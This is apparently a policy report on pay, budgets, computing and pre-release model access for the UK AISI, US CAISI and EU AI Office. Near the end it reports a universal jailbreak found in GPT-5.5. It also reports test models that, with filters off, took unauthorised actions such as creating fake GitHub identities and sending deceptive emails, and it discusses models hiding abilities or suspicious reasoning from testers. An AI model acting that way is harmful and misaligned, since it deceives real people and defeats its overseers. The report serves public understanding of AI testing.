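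The Tech Force had 35 interested people per job and offered salaries of at least $150,000, but it still took five months for 10 of them to start work. Higher pay would have done little to speed up hiring. But the Tech Force mostly wants young software and data engineers, whom government can afford. AI testing bodies also need a few people who have trained or attacked frontier models, and salary is a much bigger obstacle to hiring them.

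### What the jobs pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff on its own scale. Its August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists £65,000 to £75,000 for Level 3, the lowest technical level, and £145,000 for Level 7, the highest. Each salary combines a base close to what other civil servants earn with a "technical allowance" that brings the total nearer to market rates. At Level 7, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. Staff receive the allowance in their monthly pay and can spend it as they like.

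The split between base salary and allowance affects pensions because AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary only. For someone at Level 7, this is about £21,600 a year. If AISI paid the same percentage on the full salary, it would contribute about £42,000. Between its June and August adverts, AISI raised base rates by £2,700 to £3,580 and cut allowances by the same amounts, so new recruits in August got a slightly better pension and the same total salary.

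Most researchers start well below Level 7. AISI expected to fill its June research post at Level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000, and would consider Level 5 for an exceptional candidate. Senior leaders can earn more than £145,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

The American ceiling is almost the same. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, uses a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee in its cost model for CAISI. In 2025, this was the top salary in Washington for GS-15, the highest grade on the main federal pay scale. The model's "all-in" cost of about $350,000 per employee adds the agency's overheads to this salary. With bonuses and awards, people on this scale can receive up to $250,600 a year. NIST can use special authorities to pay senior scientists above the GS-15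 limit, and the institute thinks CAISI would need them for team leaders.

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, Kabir (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, citing the company's updated IPO prospectus. Over a full year, that would be about $1.28 million per employee. The average covers everyone from researchers to office staff, and a senior researcher probably costs more. A few very large awards may also raise the average well above what a typical employee receives. Salvador and colleagues, using figures from the pay website Levels.fyi, put median pay for software engineers in the AI industry at just over $500,000.

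The table compares a senior researcher's annual pay in each place. The Anthropic column splits the company-wide average into an illustrative $400,000 salary and shares, although some of the amount shown as shares will be benefits and payroll taxes.

| | AISI, Level 7 | US government, top of GS-15 | Anthropic, average employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | £145,000 (about $195,000) | $195,200 | $400,000 (assumed) |
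| Employer's pension contribution | £21,600 (about $29,000) | Federal pension scheme, not counted | Not shown separately |
| Shares | None | None | About $880,000 (remainder) |
| Total | About $224,000 | $195,200 plus pension | About $1.28 million |

On these assumptions, the company pays about twice AISI's salary and nearly six times its total pay. The multiple is uncertain, but most of the gap comes from shares, which have no equivalent in any civil service pay scale. Even if a government doubled its salaries, it would not be offering an asset that might be worth ten times as much in three years. The shares could also fall, and employees may have to wait to sell them, so a cautious person would value them below their stated price.

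AISI could not afford to match the company average. Paying 100 technical staff $1.28 million each would cost $128 million a year, while its annual funding is £66 million (about $89 million).

### Clearance and nationality

Vetting can rule out candidates AISI wants and can afford. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, who leads the red team that tries to break models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who came to London after studying at Harvard. For non-technical roles, AISI must follow the civil service's nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens, people with settled status and a few other groups.

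Security clearance depends on how long someone has lived in Britain. For the August post, AISI required Security Check (SC) clearance, for which candidates "should normally" have been resident for five years. Its careers page gives a shorter period for SC and the lower-level counter-terrorist check, usually at least two recent years, and says the highest level usually needs ten or more. A researcher arriving from San Francisco could therefore get a visa and a job offer but not clearance for some of the most sensitive work.

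AISI keeps more candidates eligible by setting its security clearance requirement job by job, and much of its research needs no high-level clearance. But advising the intelligence agencies on whether a model could help build a weapon probably does require it. For that work, AISI has to choose from people who have lived in Britain long enough to qualify, while most frontier AI companies do most of their hiring in California. The American government has a similar problem, since most federal jobs are open only to citizens and many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens.

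### Shares and former employers

People who have worked at an AI company know things that testers need to know, such as which shortcuts developers take when a release is close, but they may also own shares in that company. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it might soon be worth $900 billion. At those valuations, each £1,000 of shares would have grown to as much as £225,000, before accounting for dilution from new shares.

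American ethics rules can force new officials to sell most of their shares in technology companies, and Salvador and colleagues count this among the main reasons experts stay away from government. For an engineer whose wealth is mostly shares in an employer, the sale could cost far more than the cut in salary. But in March 2026 the Justice Department approved a plan for managers whom the Tech Force borrows from private companies to keep their deferred compensation, which may include shares they have yet to receive, while they work for the government. Nextgov/FCW reported that ethics experts are uneasy about the plan. It is harder to defend for someone who tests their own company's model than for someone who repairs a benefits system.

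Selling the shares may not be enough, as Collin Burns, CAISI's chosen director, found in April 2026. He had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is close to ideal experience for running a body that tests their models. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that he was removed after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, relying on the Washington Post, adds that the White House acted when it realised he had worked there. In Mitchell's milder account, Burns was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

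None of these accounts mentions shares or a decision from which Burns would have had to withdraw. The objection was to his former employer, Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply chain risk. A respectable argument against appointing Burns was that a director who stood aside from every decision about Anthropic would have missed some of CAISI's most important work. But if the White House made that argument, it did so remarkably late, since Burns's career was already public knowledge.

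Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, did not have this problem but still left after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department had not named one by November. An Anthropic researcher considering a job at CAISI in 2026 would have had good reason to wonder how long it might last.

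Conflicts of interest also arise when people move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether some conflicts were too serious for an official to manage by stepping out of particular decisions, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Clifford gave up the ARIA post three days later, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

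Unlike ARIA staff, AISI staff test AI models, so they see companies' unreleased products and may later want jobs with those companies or their competitors. Banning such moves for several years would protect the companies' secrets and make testers less tempted to please a future employer. But it would also deter people who plan to work in government for only two years, and AISI depends on them.

### Why people come, and why they leave

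AISI's supporters say it can pay less because it offers work that matters and access that no company can give. This argument has some merit, since an AISI researcher can compare the private reasoning of models from several competing companies, while a company employee mostly sees the reasoning of their own company's models. AISI also offers early responsibility, freedom from product deadlines and contact with ministers. The Star reports that many of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars.

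The best-documented move from an AI company to government is that of Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind for AISI and became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination on AI was important and that too few people worked on it. In *Reflections on AISI*, which announced his departure in May 2026, he called the job his favourite to date. He had expected to give up technical research to advise on policy, but came to see this as "a bad take" because there was far more room for research outside the companies than he had thought. He also found that working in government became easier over time, as good results persuaded officials to allow AISI more freedom.

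These accounts come from people who took the job, so they leave out engineers who saw the salary and didn't apply. Figures on the whole field are less encouraging. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, and 20% went to universities. In 2011, about 41% went to each. An earlier edition put government's share below 1%.

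Those figures are several years old, and pay is only one explanation for them. Companies also have most of the computing power and the newest models, so even a graduate who didn't care about money might choose to work at one. Irving himself wrote that some research is easiest inside a company, particularly work needing very large training runs or complete access to a frontier model's internals. AISI's offer of access is therefore less attractive than it first appears to people who want to do that kind of research.

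AISI has also lost several founders. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The careers page now lists Irving and Yarin Gal, the Oxford professor who was its research director, as former staff. Jade Leung moved to a part-time role in September 2026. Adam Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott as director on an interim basis, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported, and Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

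Pay doesn't fully explain these departures. Irving left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco area and start a non-profit research organisation, and he planned to keep advising AISI. Leung also left for personal reasons. People rarely say in public that they left for more money, but neither of them went straight to an AI company. Very high pay doesn't guarantee that people will stay, either. According to Kabir, a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September 2026, after a year.

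A company can replace an experienced researcher by making another large offer. AISI usually has to wait for someone whose family, finances and residency happen to suit a job in London. Irving asked experienced researchers in his farewell post to "come and do my job", but AI companies pay people at that level the most.

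## Budgets and computing power compared with AI companies

Testing bodies spend most of their money on salaries, so the budget largely determines how many testers a government can employ. The rest of the budget pays for computing, secure premises and outside contracts. AI companies spend vastly more, but testing bodies don't have to build or sell products, so the spending gap is a poor measure of how much money good testing needs.

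### What governments spend

The British government has promised AISI £240 million for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the sum in June 2025, when the Treasury settled departments' budgets. AISI's former parent ministry, DSIT (2026), repeated it a year later in its *Annual report and accounts*.

DSIT's *Main Estimate memorandum* (2026) set out the same amount for AISI's research and development in 2026–27, which was £9 million, or 13%, less than the year before. The cut took effect in April 2026, the month of Mythos Preview's limited release. AISI's own figure of £66 million a year is slightly higher, perhaps because it includes costs that the ministry does not count as research.

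The ministry had money for other AI work. In the same plan, it raised the capital budget of its Digital Economy Unit by £150.3 million, mainly to expand public supercomputers and invest in British AI companies. That increase was two and a half times AISI's research budget.

Ministers changed course in October, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If the government spreads the money over the three years after 2026–27, AISI's annual funding will rise from about £60 million to £100 million. The £120 million was about a fifth of a package that Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put at around £600 million, with the largest part going to defences against biological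 threats. Four days later, Koopman (2026) counted more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms in *Budget 2026*.

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, a third of it from the two-year loan described earlier. It employs roughly 30 people, according to Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which fits AISI's own figure of £66 million. The ministry's figure of £60 million gives a ratio of about 5.4.

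The president asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress breaks this into an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. The White House prepared the request before Mythos Preview came out, but the request is still larger than the $20 million a year that the House bill to codify the centre would authorise. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI would lose a third of its funding if Congress again appropriated $10 million.

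The EU AI Office is harder to compare because it is part of a Commission directorate-general, and the Commission pays the office's permanent staff as it pays its other officials. The office also buys outside help, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with evaluating models.

### What a full testing centre would cost

The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. A limited version would cost $26 million. The institute estimated how many staff each task would need, using interviews with evaluation organisations and the staffing of bodies such as AISI. It then multiplied those numbers by an all-in cost of about $350,000 per person, which is 1.8 times the flat salary it assumes.

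| Line | Cost a year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in government | $3.5 million | Recruiting researchers, hackathons, joint work with the military research agency DARPA |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Tests for weapons knowledge, hidden backdoors and resistance to attack; security standards |
| Monitoring and running evaluations | $13.7 million | Testing American and foreign models; tracking AI use abroad with the intelligence agencies |
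| Findings and outside relations | $10.2 million | Briefings, international standards bodies, work with industry |
| Leadership, support staff and overheads | About $19 million | Managers, operations and other running costs |
| Contracts and grants | About $7 million | Specialists whom the centre does not employ |
| Computing | About $6 million | Running models and tests |
| Total | $84 million | |

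The Institute for Progress gives the first four amounts and the total. The other three are calculated from its percentages. The institute adds 10% to staff costs for overheads, then sets contracts at 10% and computing at 8% of the resulting sum.

Staff numbers and the cost of each employee affect the total most, because the institute calculates every other cost as a percentage of staff costs. The $84 million total implies about 185 employees, six times as many as CAISI has now. Twenty more employees would add about $9 million, while doubling the computing share would add less than $6 million. The institute admits that its flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, so the actual total depends on how many of each the centre hires.

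The largest budget line, developing evaluations, also depends on an optimistic assumption. The Institute for Progress expects a finished test to run for many years before it needs major updates, so engineers can move to other work after the first wave of building. This may be true of tests for backdoors in a model, but it is much less likely for tests of hacking ability, which have tended to become too easy for recent models. If the centre had to keep rebuilding its tests, it would need those engineers permanently and have to hire others to run the evaluations.

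The estimate is lower than a self-sufficient centre would cost because it assumes that other agencies would help develop the chemical, biological and nuclear tests and that outside researchers would do much of the work on backdoors. It also uses AISI's staffing as a guide, so it indicates what a centre like AISI would cost in Washington, but not whether AISI itself is large enough.

With $26 million, the centre could run basic tests of new models for the most serious dangers. It would have little time for industry or foreign partners, and none for the hackathons or the DARPA work. The president's request of $27 million would pay for roughly this level of work.

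The Federation of American Scientists' earlier *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimated that an enlarged CAISI would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The Institute for Progress's figure of $84 million is within this range. The federation adds $155 million to $275 million in set-up costs, largely because it wants the centre to have its own highly secure computing facility. The Institute for Progress does not budget separately for one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the government should be able to hold a company's model on its own machines.

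CAISI could get more money without an act of Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress considers roughly 70% of it flexible. The extra $69 million for a full centre would be about 9% of the flexible part, though it would come at the expense of other NIST laboratories. Other agencies could also pay CAISI for evaluations, but CAISI would then have the same problem as 18F of depending on customers. The Institute for Progress doubts that such stopgaps would fund even a limited centre.

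### The gap measured in hours

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $7.7 million an hour over the quarter's 2,208 hours. The table shows how long the company would need, at that rate, to bring in as much as each annual budget.

| Annual budget | Amount | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
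| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $15 million | 2 hours |
| CAISI, president's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 3.5 hours |
| AISI, research plan for 2026–27 | £60 million (about $80 million) | 10.5 hours |
| Full CAISI, Institute for Progress | $84 million | 11 hours |
| Enlarged CAISI, top of the Federation of American Scientists' range | $155 million | 20 hours |

These comparisons are limited evidence of how far CAISI has fallen behind, because they change with a company's sales. A year earlier, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, CAISI's $15 million would have equaled about 24 hours of it. By this measure CAISI fell twelve times further behind in a year, but selling to more customers did not mean Anthropic's models needed twelve times as much testing.

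Anthropic's costs are a slightly better measure than its revenue. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so it spent about $17.6 billion. Most of that went to work that a tester does not have to do, such as training models, serving customers and selling subscriptions. The company's spending on testing its own models for danger would be the most useful comparison, but AI companies do not usually publish that figure.

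The Institute for Progress makes similar comparisons to argue that a full centre would be affordable. The $84 million cost is about the price of one F-35A fighter and less than the Department of War spends in an hour. These comparisons suggest that the United States can pay, but they don't show whether $84 million is the right amount. The institute also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave testing the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That looks too high, because Britain spends £66 million on AISI out of roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending, and the same share of roughly $7 trillion in federal spending would be about $350 million.

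Comparing individual researchers is more informative, because a tester and a company researcher do some of the same work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, which outside customers pay. That is $528,000 over 220 working days. The Institute for Progress's 8% share for computing comes to about $31,000 a year per employee, which the median OpenAI researcher would use up in 13 working days.

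This comparison also exaggerates the gap. OpenAI can run its own models for less than it charges customers, and its researchers use them to build new systems as well as to study existing ones. Some of CAISI's employees would be managers or policy staff who need little computing. But even if a tester used only a quarter as much AI as the OpenAI researcher, it would cost $132,000 a year, more than four times the amount in the cost model. The computing budget in the cost model is enough only if most tests are cheap or companies supply much of the computing.

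### Costs that rise as models improve

Some of a testing body's costs do not rise as AI companies train more expensive models. Meetings on international standards, for example, cost about the same whether a new model took $100 million or $1 billion to train. The testing body also pays no more when a company's number of customers doubles.

The amount of computing power needed varies from test to test. A model that can work on a problem for two days needs a longer test than one that stops after ten minutes, and testers may have to repeat the attempt many times to get a reliable result. Testers also usually need the newest model, so they benefit less than other customers when older models become cheaper.

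Setting aside a fixed percentage of a testing budget for computing is risky because computing needs could grow faster than other costs. If the computing needed for a full set of tests doubled every year and the rest of the $84 million budget stayed the same, computing would rise from about $6 million to $91 million after four years. That would be more than all the other lines together, and the total would reach about $170 million. Nobody knows whether the need will double every year, but a government that plans its testing budget around salaries could run short of computing even when it has enough staff.

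Longer tests also take more staff time. The Institute for Progress points out that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn, for example, whether the model failed because the question was faulty. AI tools can do some of this reading, but the tester then has to pay for the tools and check that they haven't missed anything. Specialists who can judge the results are likely to cost more as companies raise their pay.

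Some evaluations need a model's weights, so the tester has to run the model on its own computers in a secure facility. This does not take many chips. The Federation of American Scientists cites a proposal for a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, so even a 512-chip cluster would have about 3% as many.

Protecting the cluster is the expensive part. Anyone who stole a frontier model's weights would have the model without paying to train it, and hostile governments would have good reason to try. The federation therefore proposes a facility with no connection to outside networks, built to Security Level 5, the highest level in a guide by the research organisation RAND. It notes that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is that secure, so the government would need new research before it could finish the building.

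Even with enough money, the facility cannot be built quickly. In the federation's timetable, construction would begin 12 to 18 months after the programme starts, and AI companies may release several generations of models in that time. The federation warns that if the facility comes too late, the centre will be unable to hold model weights without an unacceptable risk of theft, which would severely limit its tests. A government therefore has to pay for the building before it knows which models it will need to examine there. Annual budgets make that difficult, and the federation would prefer Congress to commit money for several years at once.

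### Public supercomputers

Governments own some of the largest computers outside the technology industry, and testing bodies can use them. Britain's AI Research Resource is a group of machines that includes Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. DSIT has committed £1 billion to increase the programme's capacity twentyfold. AISI advertises priority access to this and other public computing to attract researchers.

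The American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, has been a pilot since 2024. The House science committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 for a bill that would put it into law, Roll Call reported. The program is meant to give researchers and students computing power and data, so that advanced research does not happen only inside large companies. It could help train future testers and support academic work on evaluation methods, but its sponsors did not design it for urgent tests of unreleased models.

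The Energy Department's laboratories are better suited to secret work. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that CAISI use their classified computers until it has a secure facility, and continue using other laboratory machines for less sensitive tests after that. Sharing makes financial sense because the federation estimates that operating the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory costs $200 million to $300 million a year, more than its highest estimate for running all of an enlarged CAISI.

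However, supercomputing centres normally allocate much of their time in advance, and a tester may have only days or weeks before a model's release. A government would have to let testers interrupt other work or keep some capacity free for them. The federation suggests exploring a national computing reserve for AI emergencies, which could serve this purpose if officials counted the arrival of a dangerous new model as an emergency.

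Public computers are most useful for open-weight models. A testing body can download such a model, run it as often as it likes and change its safeguards without asking the developer. It can also train small models to study how deception or hidden backdoors arise. But a larger public supercomputer doesn't help test a closed model whose weights stay on the company's servers. Britain's twentyfold expansion will therefore do more for research and for tests of open-weight models than for tests of the strongest American models.

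### Free use of company models

Companies can let governments use their closed models without handing over the weights. The largest recent British example is at the planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI and will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. The government is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million, at face value, in credits for using their models.

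The credits probably cost the companies less than £200 million to provide, since their prices normally include a margin above the cost of running a model. The lab still benefits, as its public funding could not pay for so much use of frontier models. The companies may also gain a future customer, because scientists who build their tools around one company's model will find it inconvenient to switch when the credits run out.

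HM Treasury presented the October package partly as a way to reduce dependence on other countries. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the same announcement, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The new chip design centre and the money for British AI firms fit that aim, but the credits from two American companies do not.

This kind of dependence is more awkward for AISI or CAISI than for the Biosecurity Lab. A laboratory that tracks diseases can use a company's model without having to judge the company, but a tester that relies on free access has to publish unwelcome findings about its supplier. Even without a threat, the tester would know that the company could respond by reducing the credits or limiting how quickly the tester can send requests, either of which would make the next evaluation less thorough.

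Testing a model on a company's servers may also let the company see the tester's questions and learn how the evaluation works, unless the agreement prevents it. The company could then train its next model on similar questions, even without intending to cheat, and that model's score would no longer show how it handles unfamiliar tasks. Paying for access would not prevent this; only strict rules on how the company stores and uses the requests, or a secure copy of the model under the tester's control, would.

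Private donations could create similar pressures. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would set up a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support parts of NIST, including CAISI. The Institute for Progress wants the foundation to pay for fellowships and joint projects while public money covers the core work. That division would protect CAISI's tests from donor pressure better than a general donation would, but only if Congress appropriated enough for the core work.

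Paying list prices for all its AI use would make a testing body more independent, but it would be very expensive. If 100 of AISI's technical staff each used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, the bill would be about $53 million a year, or two-thirds of the institute's planned research budget for 2026–27. AISI could reduce the bill by negotiating discounts and reserving the heaviest use for testing the most dangerous abilities. A separate public budget for model use would also help, because losing a company's credits would then make testing more expensive but not unaffordable.

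## How government testers get a model before release

Before a model is released, only its developer has it, so government testers need access as well as enough staff and computers. British and American testers depend on companies agreeing to share unreleased models. The European Union can compel a company to give inspectors access to a model, but its law mostly applies once the model is on the market.

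### Voluntary agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements letting the institute that later became CAISI test their major new models before and after release. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

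Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had not yet released.

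The British arrangements grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers accepted that governments should test their models before release. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

A company can legally decline to share a particular model with either government, in which case the testers have to wait for the public version. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing window, so the time available depends on the company's launch plans. Companies probably cooperate because they get free work from skilled testers, some of whom know classified details about weapons, and because refusing might encourage legislators to make testing compulsory.

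An agreement to share a model does not guarantee access to the version the public will use. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that AISI could not properly test the final configuration before the launch. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

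Making the tests compulsory would not necessarily solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to make CAISI evaluations mandatory. Under the proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline, and CAISI could not block the release even if it finished in time. The institute concluded that the rule would have real force only if CAISI had enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

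### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump added another voluntary route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold.
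2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

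The order sets a window of up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. A developer that offers three days still complies. News reports often inaccurately describe this as a 30-day review before public release.

The order's tests cover only hacking. They would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives NIST's director a consulting role and leaves the main decisions to the security agencies.

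The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

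### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details in a framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and a White House official said the deadline had been met. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with those companies and several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

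Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the August meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. Officials from several parts of the administration would review each model. During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access.

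The White House also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers would then examine roughly what customers will get, which should reduce the problem AISI had with GPT-5.5. But the launch may be only a few weeks away by then, leaving little time to fix a problem that requires retraining. Testing an earlier version would leave more time for repairs, though the results might not apply to the finished model.

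Developers can legally refuse to take part, since the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Refusing could still be risky. In June, the administration restricted Anthropic's Fable model through export controls. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

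Think tanks across the political spectrum concluded that the system was voluntary in name only. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto approval regime. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) made the same case. They have strong evidence from June, when the government restricted or delayed two companies' models within weeks. It is less clear that a company would suffer merely for declining a review, because no such refusal has become public.

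Secrecy makes that risk harder to judge. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), complained that a voluntary framework for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public cannot judge the quality of tests it never sees. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to which models qualify or how long a review lasts.

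### Europe's power to demand access

The EU AI Act lets regulators evaluate a general-purpose model without the company's consent. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the model's provider. If these do not show whether the company is obeying the law, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

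To evaluate a model, the European Commission can require access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts. It sets the deadline for access. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal.

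These powers are much stronger than AISI's or CAISI's, but they don't guarantee time to test a model before release. Most of the act's duties begin when a company places a model on the European market, and the act doesn't cover research, testing or development before then. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a certain amount of training computation, which can happen months before launch. The AI Office learns from the notice that the model exists but doesn't get access to it.

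| Route | Can the company refuse? | What follows a refusal | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agreements | Yes | AISI can test the public version | Whatever the company allows |
| CAISI's agreements | Yes | CAISI can test the public version | Whatever the company allows |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, on paper | No legal penalty, but the administration has other ways to apply pressure | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
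| EU AI Act | No | Fines or restrictions on sale in the EU | None guaranteed |

### Levels of access

Testers who get a model early can learn much more about it if the company also lets them see how it works and how it was made. This applies, for example, when they want to know whether a new model could help someone break into a hospital's computer network.

Government testers who have only the public product can find out what an ordinary customer could get from it. They might ask the model for help with an attack, rephrase the request when it refuses, and measure how long its safeguards hold. If it keeps refusing, they still don't know whether it could carry out the attack.

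Testers use a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do. The developer either switches off the filters around the model or supplies a copy that it has not trained to refuse requests. The results matter even if the public version is well protected, because a thief or a skilled user might remove the protection.

Testing models without safeguards can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access with important cyber-safety filters turned off. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI has since begun building new network controls and live monitoring.

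Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary. The full text can help testers understand why an attack failed, such as whether the model lacked a tool, misunderstood the task or decided not to try because it suspected a test. The text is not a complete record, because a model can reach an answer for reasons it does not write down.

A model might also hide an ability without mentioning it in its reasoning. To look for this, testers need access to the model's weights and its internal activity as it works. They can strengthen or suppress some of that activity, or briefly retrain the model, and see whether it suddenly becomes better at the attack. They can run these experiments on their own secure computers or have the company run them. Companies are careful about giving this access because of the risk of theft.

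Information about training helps testers judge whether to trust their other results. If the hospital exercise was in the training data, a model with a high score may simply have remembered the answer. If the developer trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, their absence from a transcript is weak evidence that the model had none. Testers can get this information from documents and interviews, which need almost no computing power, but they may have to ask for some of the company's most valuable trade secrets.

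Testers can combine these levels in other ways. For example, an official with detailed training records but no access to the model's weights could spot a test whose questions had appeared in the training data. The European Commission can demand some of this information by law, while AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for it.

### The dispute over AISI's access

For most of its existence, AISI needed only the developers' consent to test their models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model almost entirely to American organisations, but it also gave AISI access. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried about being left out.

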